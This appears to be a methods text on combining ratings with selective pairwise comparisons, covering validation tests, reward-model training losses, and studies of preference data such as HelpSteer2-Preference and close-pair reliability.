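Which data to hold out depends on whether the scores describe a group or one person. For group scores, the researcher should hold out all the data from some participants, as in the light-field study. For individual scores, the researcher should divide each person's directly compared pairs into about five sets, hold out one set at a time, and predict its results from the rest. Both comparisons of a repeated pair should go in the same set, because otherwise the model would be fitted to one answer and tested on the other.

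The researcher should also leave a held-out pair blank in the fit instead of filling it in from the ratings. Choices such as the weight of filled-in wins must not depend on the comparisons in the final test, or the result will look too good.

A study the size of the ultrasound experiment would have 131 tied pairs, about 13 for each of ten people. The items in a tied pair have the same rating, so predicting their order from ratings alone is right half the time. The standard error of the percentage correct is about 4 points if a person's two answers always agree, and about 3 points if they are independent. The study could probably distinguish 60% correct predictions from chance, but not 53%.

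The random far-apart pairs from the audit of filled-in outcomes should be tested separately from close pairs. Scores may predict far-apart pairs well and still be useless for close ones, and a single average over both kinds would hide the difference.

#### Compare with simple alternatives

The researcher should then compare the log-likelihood and the percentage correct with those of a few simpler predictions:

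1. A coin flip, which gives every outcome a 50% chance.
2. Ratings alone, with probabilities taken from the data. If the higher-rated item won 70% of comparisons at a gap of one in the fitting data, the prediction for that gap is 70%. For ties it is 50%.
3. Comparisons alone, with the skipped pairs left blank and a penalty to keep the scores finite.

If the combined scores do worse than the coin flip but pick the right winner clearly more than half the time, they are probably stretched. If they beat the ratings but not the comparisons alone, filling in wins didn't help for the kind of pair in the test. If they don't beat the ratings even when both use a suitable value of c, the study has no evidence that the comparisons improved the scores.

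The difference between two methods needs its own confidence interval, again computed by resampling participants. Where possible, some participants should spend the second session rating the items again instead of comparing them. This control, which the light-field study lacked, shows whether the comparisons were a better use of the time than more ratings.

#### Compare a small subset fully

Comparisons held out from the normal procedure can test the scores only on pairs that the ratings selected. To include other pairs, people can also compare every pair in a small subset of the items. With 15 items, the subset could be six items from different parts of the scale, which make 15 pairs. This adds at most 15 judgments per person, and fewer if the normal procedure already includes some of those pairs.

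The researcher fits the Bradley-Terry model to the subset without any filled-in outcomes and compares the distances between items with those in the combined scores. If the best and worst of the six items are 3 points apart in the subset and 7 in the combined scores, the combined scores are probably stretched. The researcher should choose the subset before the comparisons begin and have people compare every pair in it, whatever the items' ratings. In a larger study, a separate group could judge the subset to keep the two sets of data independent.

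Hamilton and Tawn used the 20 essays in a similar way, but calculated the reference scores from all the data, including the adaptive comparisons. This gave them about 45 judgments per essay, but it also meant that the reference scores shared some data with the scores being checked.

#### Repeat some judgments

No method can predict a person's choices perfectly if the person would answer differently the next time. If someone chooses the same item with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability

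a = p² + (1 − p)².

When p is 0.6, the answers agree only 52% of the time. If 75% of the repeated answers agree and the pairs are about equally difficult, p is about 0.85, so even perfect scores would predict only about 85% of the choices. Predicting 65% of the choices correctly is close to the limit if 55% of the repeated answers agree, since p is then about 0.66, but it is a poor result if 90% of the repeated answers agree.

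Studies that compare tied pairs twice already have these repeats. Raters should also compare a few pairs with other rating gaps twice, with the same precautions against remembering their first answer or favoring one side.

#### Change the weight and the penalty

Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with different settings and compare the held-out predictions, the order of the items and the distances between them. Weights of 0, 0.4 and 1 for the filled-in wins are a reasonable start, along with the weaker and stronger penalties recommended earlier. In the essay data, depending on the penalty, the spread ranged from 1.43 to 4.60 for adaptive pairs but only from 1.24 to 1.52 for all the data. A range as wide as the first means that the settings determine the distances more than people's choices do.

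If the tests show stretching, the researcher can try to correct it by simulation. Hamilton and Tawn estimated the scores, used them to simulate the whole study 40 times with the same rule for choosing pairs, and fitted the model to each simulated dataset. They subtracted the average change in each item's score from its original estimate. If an item's original estimate is 3.0 and the simulations give it 3.6 on average, the corrected score is 2.4. In their tests with 100 items, this removed almost all the bias from adaptive selection.

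For selective comparison, the simulation would have to include the rating errors, the selection of pairs and the filled-in wins, so it needs a realistic estimate of the rating noise. The corrected scores should go through the same held-out test as the original scores.

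## Collecting preference data for reward models

Developers of language models collect far more comparisons than most rating studies do. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Another model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's first public dataset of this kind contains more than 160,000 pairs. Ratings could in principle reduce the number of comparisons needed, as they did for touches on the forearm. The size of the reduction depends on how many responses each prompt has, and a reward model also uses comparisons differently from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

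### How a reward model learns

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. For each comparison, the training loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher.

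In the fits described so far, every item had its own score, and a new item had none until someone compared it. A reward model calculates all its scores with one neural network, so a judgment about one response changes the scores of many others, including responses that nobody has seen yet. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model with 70 billion parameters and an added layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single number.

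A reward model can make use of very sparse data because it can learn from what the chosen responses have in common. Ten thousand prompts with two responses each give 10,000 unconnected pairs, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit could only rank the two responses within each pair. A reward model may gain more from one comparison on a new prompt than from a more exact ranking of responses to an old one. Because its purpose is to judge new responses, developers have to test it on prompts that they left out of training.

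The two responses in a pair normally share a prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on the differences between rewards, so the data don't determine how rewards compare between prompts. On one benchmark, the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

The network's rewards can also grow without limit. Once it orders every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss. Stopping training early limits this growth, much as a penalty on large rewards would. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one epoch because a second greatly increased the validation loss. Filled-in wins also push rewards toward extremes because they all favor the higher-rated response.

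### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose one person rates eight responses to a prompt 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. They form 28 pairs:

| Rating gap | Pairs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | compared |
| 1 | 12 | compared |
| 2 | 8 | filled in |
| 3 | 3 | filled in |
| 4 | 1 | filled in |

The researcher fills in 12 pairs, and the person compares the other 16. Including the eight ratings, the person makes 24 judgments, compared with 28 for a full set of comparisons. If the person compares tied pairs twice, as in the ultrasound experiment, the total is also 28.

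With fewer responses, the ratings take more work than they save. The next table is based on the assumptions that ratings are independent and spread evenly over five levels, so that 48% of pairs differ by two points or more, and that people compare each remaining pair once.

| Responses per prompt | Comparisons without ratings | Average ratings and comparisons with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
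| 4 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 120 | 78.4 |

With two responses to a prompt, a person makes two ratings to avoid at most one comparison. With four responses, the person makes four ratings to avoid an average of 2.9 comparisons. Real ratings often cluster, so they avoid even fewer comparisons.

Most public datasets have only a few responses per prompt. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has two, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, has four. Selective comparison would save work only if developers sampled many more responses to each prompt, and they might prefer to put that effort into new prompts.

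In the table, a rating and a comparison count as the same amount of work. Someone who has just read and rated eight responses may compare two of them quickly from memory, which would favor selective comparison. Ratings are also useful on their own because they can show that all the responses to a prompt are bad.

### Turning the outcomes into training data

The simplest approach is to train the reward model on every outcome as a chosen-rejected pair. In the example, that makes 16 direct and 12 filled-in pairs. The filled-in pairs all reuse the same eight ratings, so they should count for less than the direct ones. The developer can do this by multiplying their loss by a weight below 1.

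#### Soft labels

A soft label replaces a certain win with a probability p:

loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d),

where d is the first response's lead in reward. The loss is lowest when d = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.9 this is a lead of 2.20, so the model has no reason to push the two rewards any further apart.

This suits selective comparison well because a Bradley-Terry fit already gives a probability for every pair. But if the fit counts filled-in wins as full wins, its scores are probably too far apart and its probabilities too extreme. It is safer to estimate the probabilities from audited comparisons at each rating gap.

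Developers have also chosen the probability for each strength of preference by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite an example that uses 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these values imply score differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, which may not match how consistently people choose.

#### Margins and weights

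Many datasets record how much better the chosen response is. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used this information by subtracting a margin m from the lead:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues later proposed leaving the lead unchanged and multiplying the whole loss by the strength of the preference. The table shows how strongly one comparison of strength 3 pushes the two rewards apart under each loss.

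| Current lead of the chosen response | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Training with the margin still strongly widens the score gap in a pair that the model already orders correctly by 3 points, while the weight has its largest effect on serious mistakes.

Both methods change what a reward difference means. Suppose nine people out of ten call A "much better" and the tenth calls B "slightly better". The ordinary loss gives A a lead of ln 9, or 2.2. If "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, the weighted votes are 27 to 1 and the lead is ln 27, or 3.3, which no longer represents the share of people who prefer A.

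#### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the size of each step on the rating scale from the data. Their model places thresholds along the range of reward differences, and the probability of each answer depends on where a pair's difference falls among them. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and one response leads by 1 point. The model gives a 24% chance that a person calls that response "slightly better", a 26% chance of "better" and a 12% chance of "much better". It gives a 20% chance of no preference and an 18% chance that the person prefers the other response. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together.

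Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training pair between the correct thresholds, the best thresholds and rewards are infinite unless a penalty is added. They therefore add a penalty on the thresholds, similar to those used in ordinary Bradley-Terry fits.

They tested the method on all six combinations of three language models and two datasets. They scored the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better and worse response. A reward model's score is based on how often it prefers the better one. Averaged over the six combinations, symmetric learned thresholds scored 78.5%, weights 76.8%, margins 75.4% and soft labels 73.8%. The thresholds had the highest score in only three of the six, so the best choice depends on the model and the data. The soft labels and margins might have done better with values estimated from people's choices.

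#### Regression

A developer can also train the reward model to output a particular score for each response, usually by minimizing the squared error. Fitted Bradley-Terry scores are awkward targets. If a researcher fits each prompt separately and centers the scores on zero, the best of eight poor responses may get the same +1.5 as the best of eight excellent ones. The score depends on the other responses in the group, but the reward model takes only one response at a time as input.

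The targets therefore need a common zero, which ratings can provide. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ratings except where comparisons contradict them, and then makes the smallest changes that remove the contradictions. It applied this method to videos of robots, for which an AI model had supplied both the scores and the comparisons. In 20.15% of the pairs, the winner of the comparison had the lower score. If a response rated 3 beats one rated 4, both become 3.5 before rounding. A single contradictory comparison thus produces a tie instead of a reversal, which is a cautious way to treat it. Removing the contradictions doesn't show that the comparisons were right.

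### HelpSteer2-Preference

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different people and cover different prompts and responses, which makes it hard to tell which kind of data trains a better reward model. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2023 that the two kinds often disagree even for the same responses. Wang and colleagues later collected both kinds for HelpSteer2 and trained models on each.

#### The data

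For most prompts, three to five people judged two responses. Each person rated both on a five-level scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar preferences and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped about 10% of the prompts because those three preferences were more than two steps apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but much of the increase was inevitable because the procedure removed disagreements.

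The preferences had a 0.90 correlation with the differences in helpfulness ratings. When the two ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. This supports the main idea behind selective comparison, that people can often order items they rate equally.

Strong preferences also tended to come with wide rating gaps. Of the "much better" preferences, 93.4% had a gap of three or four points. This doesn't show how often a wide gap has the wrong order, because the percentage is a share of "much better" preferences and not of wide gaps. The same people also gave the ratings immediately before stating a preference, and may have tried to be consistent.

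#### Bradley-Terry or regression

All the reward models in the next table started from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models were trained on the ratings. The Bradley-Terry models were trained on the preferences, except in the row for converted ratings.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
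| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry on converted ratings | 92.9 |
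| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. With 2,985 tasks, the standard error of a score near 93% is about half a point, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the data, including preference strength, matters more than the data's format. Compared with the ordinary loss, Llama 2's margin brought no gain, while weighting by preference strength added 1.2 points.

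Combining the two kinds of data gave the best results. A model trained first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on weighted preferences scored 93.7. Wang and colleagues raised this to 94.1 by extending the model's change between the two stages to about 1.5 times its original size. The order of the stages mattered, probably because Bradley-Terry training produces rewards far outside the 0–4 range that regression would then have to predict.

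The gain from combining ratings and comparisons is evidence for collecting both, but it is small. Wang and colleagues tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best one, so all the scores are slightly inflated. They also found that 42 prompts in their data overlapped with the benchmark. Without those prompts, the combined model scored 93.3, whereas the regression model's 93.0 comes from training with them.

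A regression model's scores stay close to the 0–4 scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every response below a fixed score. A Bradley-Terry model is only suitable for picking the better responses to the same prompt.

#### Converted ratings

Wang and colleagues write that in early experiments, preferences converted from ratings were comparatively poor data for Bradley-Terry models. They suggest that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them, and that converting ratings can't recover preferences between equally rated responses.

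In the published test of this, the model trained on converted preferences scored 92.9 and the one trained on real preferences scored 93.7. Both started from the regression model, which had already learned from the same ratings and scored 93.0. The test is therefore less decisive than it sounds, since it mainly shows that the converted pairs contained almost nothing new.

Another test, which avoids this problem, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a language model on chosen-rejected pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses, training on the real preferences raised the model's score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on converted ones lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, both lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with real preferences and to 47.7 with converted ones. These results are stronger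 evidence against converting all of a dataset's ratings.

### Converting only the wide gaps

Wang and colleagues converted ratings into preferences without requiring a wide gap between the ratings. In selective comparison, people directly compare responses whose ratings are tied or one point apart, so their judgments would replace the least reliable part of that data. This would also capture preferences between equally rated responses. Wang and colleagues give the loss of these preferences as one reason for the poor results.

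Wang and colleagues' other explanation could still apply. A person might rate a long, thorough answer 4 and a short one 2, then prefer the short one when comparing them side by side. Such reversals should be rarer when the gap between ratings is wide, but Wang and colleagues did not train a model on data in which only wide gaps were converted to preferences. Their findings are therefore a reason to be cautious about filled-in pairs, but they don't show that such pairs do harm.

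Filled-in pairs may also have little effect, because a reward model soon learns to separate an excellent response from a terrible one, and the pair then adds almost nothing to the ordinary loss. Such pairs are most useful early in training, or when the direct comparisons contain few really bad responses. They are poorly suited to margins or large weights unless an audit has shown that they are accurate, because both make a wrong label more harmful.

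HelpSteer2-Preference contains both ratings and direct preferences for the same pairs, so researchers could use existing data to test whether converted ratings can replace direct preferences when the ratings are far apart. They could train one model on all the direct preferences, a second on the same data but with converted ratings for pairs whose ratings differ by at least two points, and a third without those pairs. If the first two perform equally well, the replacement is harmless for this dataset, and if the third does too, those pairs weren't needed.

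*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that records a win only when one video is clearly better than another. Annotators mark each generated video as a pass or a fail on criteria such as whether a body is deformed. Every pass then counts as a win over every fail, even across prompts. Unlike ordinary preference pairs, these pairs make scores comparable between prompts. Two passing videos form a tie with a soft label of 0.5. The system never pairs two failing videos, because one may be much worse than the other.

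When five people labeled some of the videos in both ways, they agreed more on pass or fail (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect) than on comparisons (0.35). Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for paintings. The best format seems to depend on which quality people are judging, since a video either contains a deformed hand or doesn't, while two good videos may be hard to rank. The resulting reward model detected deformities and violations of physics more accurately than earlier ones, but it also had a new architecture and its own training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversion contributed.

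### Fusing expert ratings with comparisons

Zhao and colleagues combined their experts' ratings and comparisons of Chinese paintings in four steps:

1. For each category of painting and each aesthetic quality, choose up to two paintings at each of the rating levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts agreed most. These are the anchors.
2. Run through all the comparisons 150 times, updating an Elo score for each painting.
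3. After each run, move the anchors' scores 15% of the way back toward the values for their ratings.
4. Convert the results to the 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

The anchors give the paintings a shared reference point, as a common zero does for prompts. A developer could include a few carefully rated responses for every prompt, and the fused scores would then be usable as regression targets. The method doesn't fill in wins, so it avoids the stretching that filled-in wins cause.

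As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the fusion with Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model, which allows ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by an average of 0.16 points on the 1–5 scale, compared with 0.28 without anchors. This shows that the choice of model hardly matters once anchors fix the scale. The agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct, because both versions used the same comparisons and anchors.

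#### Agreement and time

The experts still agreed more in their direct comparisons than in their ratings after Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of the pairs in direct comparisons, but for only 28.7% using the converted ratings.

Comparisons produced higher agreement but took the 15 experts about 108 hours in total, compared with about 7 for ratings. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the correlation with the five-expert ranking was 0.79 with one expert and 0.91 with three. Three experts needed about an hour and a half for their ratings, while one needed about seven hours for the comparisons. The correlations aren't fully comparable because each format has its own reference ranking. Still, the results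 suggest that getting a stable overall order takes less expert time with additional raters than with comparisons, and that comparisons are better saved for pairs whose order the ratings leave unclear.

#### Training a model on the scores

Zhao and colleagues then applied the same idea without human labels. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, compared every pair among 50 paintings and gave them Elo scores. It then compared each of about 3,000 other paintings with ten of the 50, which was enough to estimate a score on the same scale. The researchers trained that model to score single paintings so that its scores ranked them in the same order as the estimates.

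The model's average rank correlation with the experts' fused scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on the model's own ratings instead gave 0.557, and training on the majority results of its comparisons gave 0.628. The new model's correlation with the plain average of the experts' ratings was 0.621, so part of its advantage depends on a reference that Zhao and colleagues built in a similar way. The test also covers only 150 paintings.

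### The disagreement over close pairs

Selective comparison puts most of people's effort into close pairs, but several studies have found that models learn less from them. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs and got better results with rating gaps of at least three than with gaps of one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with DPO on UltraFeedback, where about half the pairs differ by less than a point.

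The widest gaps aren't always best either. In *AIR* (2025), gaps of two or three points gave average scores 1.3 points higher than gaps of one and 5.4 points higher than gaps of four or more. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports poor results from small gaps, but found that the worst response to a prompt was not the best choice for the rejected response. Wide gaps are also scarce. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of usable pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

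These studies are weaker evidence against selective comparison than they seem. They labeled close pairs from scores, usually given by an AI model, instead of comparing the two responses directly. When scores are noisy, a one-point gap often ranks the responses in the wrong order. The studies therefore show that researchers shouldn't convert narrow score gaps into preferences, which is also a rule of selective comparison. Most also used DPO, and a reward model may respond differently to close pairs.

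Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how strongly an already trained model favored the chosen response in each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs in which it favored that response least. Training on these pairs gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, counting reward models and DPO together.

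The two findings are compatible because "close" means different things in each. A pair can be hard for a model even though people clearly prefer one response, for example if the worse one is well written but contains a factual error. The label for such a pair is reliable, and the model can learn something new from it. Labels are less reliable for pairs that people can hardly order. Rating gaps identify only this second kind of pair, so a developer with a trained reward model could choose comparisons better by also looking at where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong.

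#### How often people repeat a close choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how reliably people make close choices. In the study, 87 people judged pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used stored information about the person, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

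| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

Because of the low figure for "slightly better", the researchers used only the "much better" answers for their reward model, which were 291 of the 821 judgments. The model predicted 72.8% of these preferences correctly, but the researchers did not compare it with a model also trained on the "slightly better" answers.

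The sample is too small to justify dropping so much data. The 15-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The measure is also strict, since it counted an answer of "about the same" the second time as a change.

A "slightly better" rating is a noisy label, but it still contains information, even with a repeat rate of 58.6%. By the earlier formula for repeated answers, which assumes equally difficult pairs and no ties, the probability p of picking the usual favorite is 0.71 for "slightly better" and 0.85 for "much better".

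Other studies have found different levels of consistency. When Zhao and colleagues had experts judge the same pairs twice, individual experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. They judged all kinds of pairs, and some may have remembered their answers, since as few as ten other judgments came between the two occasions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people often contradicted themselves when they compared complex, high-quality responses.

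#### Repeated judgments

One way to handle noisy judgments is to collect several for each pair. If p is 0.71, the majority of five independent answers picks the usual favorite about 85% of the time, making it as reliable as a single "much better" answer. However, those five judgments could instead cover five different pairs, and a reward model can average out noise across many prompts.

The results from HelpSteer2-Preference favor some repeated annotation. When Wang and colleagues restored the prompts on which annotators disagreed widely, the RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also used all the annotations instead of the three most similar. Their filter removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, but it kept a pair if three people all rated the same response "slightly better". This is a better rule than dropping every slight preference because it distinguishes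 small differences that people agree on from those they don't.

#### Soft labels and strength scales

Soft labels make it possible to train on uncertain answers without treating them as certain. With the repeat rates above, a "slightly better" answer would get a label of 0.71 and a "much better" answer 0.85. Training would then move the reward differences toward 0.9 and 1.7 points. When the two rewards are equal, the gradient of the loss with respect to their difference has a magnitude of 0.21 for the slight preference, compared with 0.5 for a certain win. A real study would need more than 75 repeats to set these values.

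Annotators can also rate how strongly they prefer one response, which takes little extra effort because they have already read both. Developers can turn these strengths into soft labels, weights or learned thresholds. Giving slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3 reduces the influence of slight preferences without discarding them, and this worked best in HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA also collected strengths for its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 samples.

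Close pairs can also be useful with a different training method. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clear pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the close ones. This worked better than DPO alone, probably because both responses in a close pair are often good. The imitation step doesn't apply to reward models, which have to learn a difference between responses.

Zhao and colleagues gave close pairs less weight by making a pair's weight proportional to its score gap when the gap was below a certain size. This raised the rank correlation from 0.660 to 0.709. Their scores came from only ten comparisons per painting, so small gaps were unreliable. If people have compared a close pair directly several times and agree on the winner, the pair's weight should depend on that agreement rather than on the gap between the two items' ratings.
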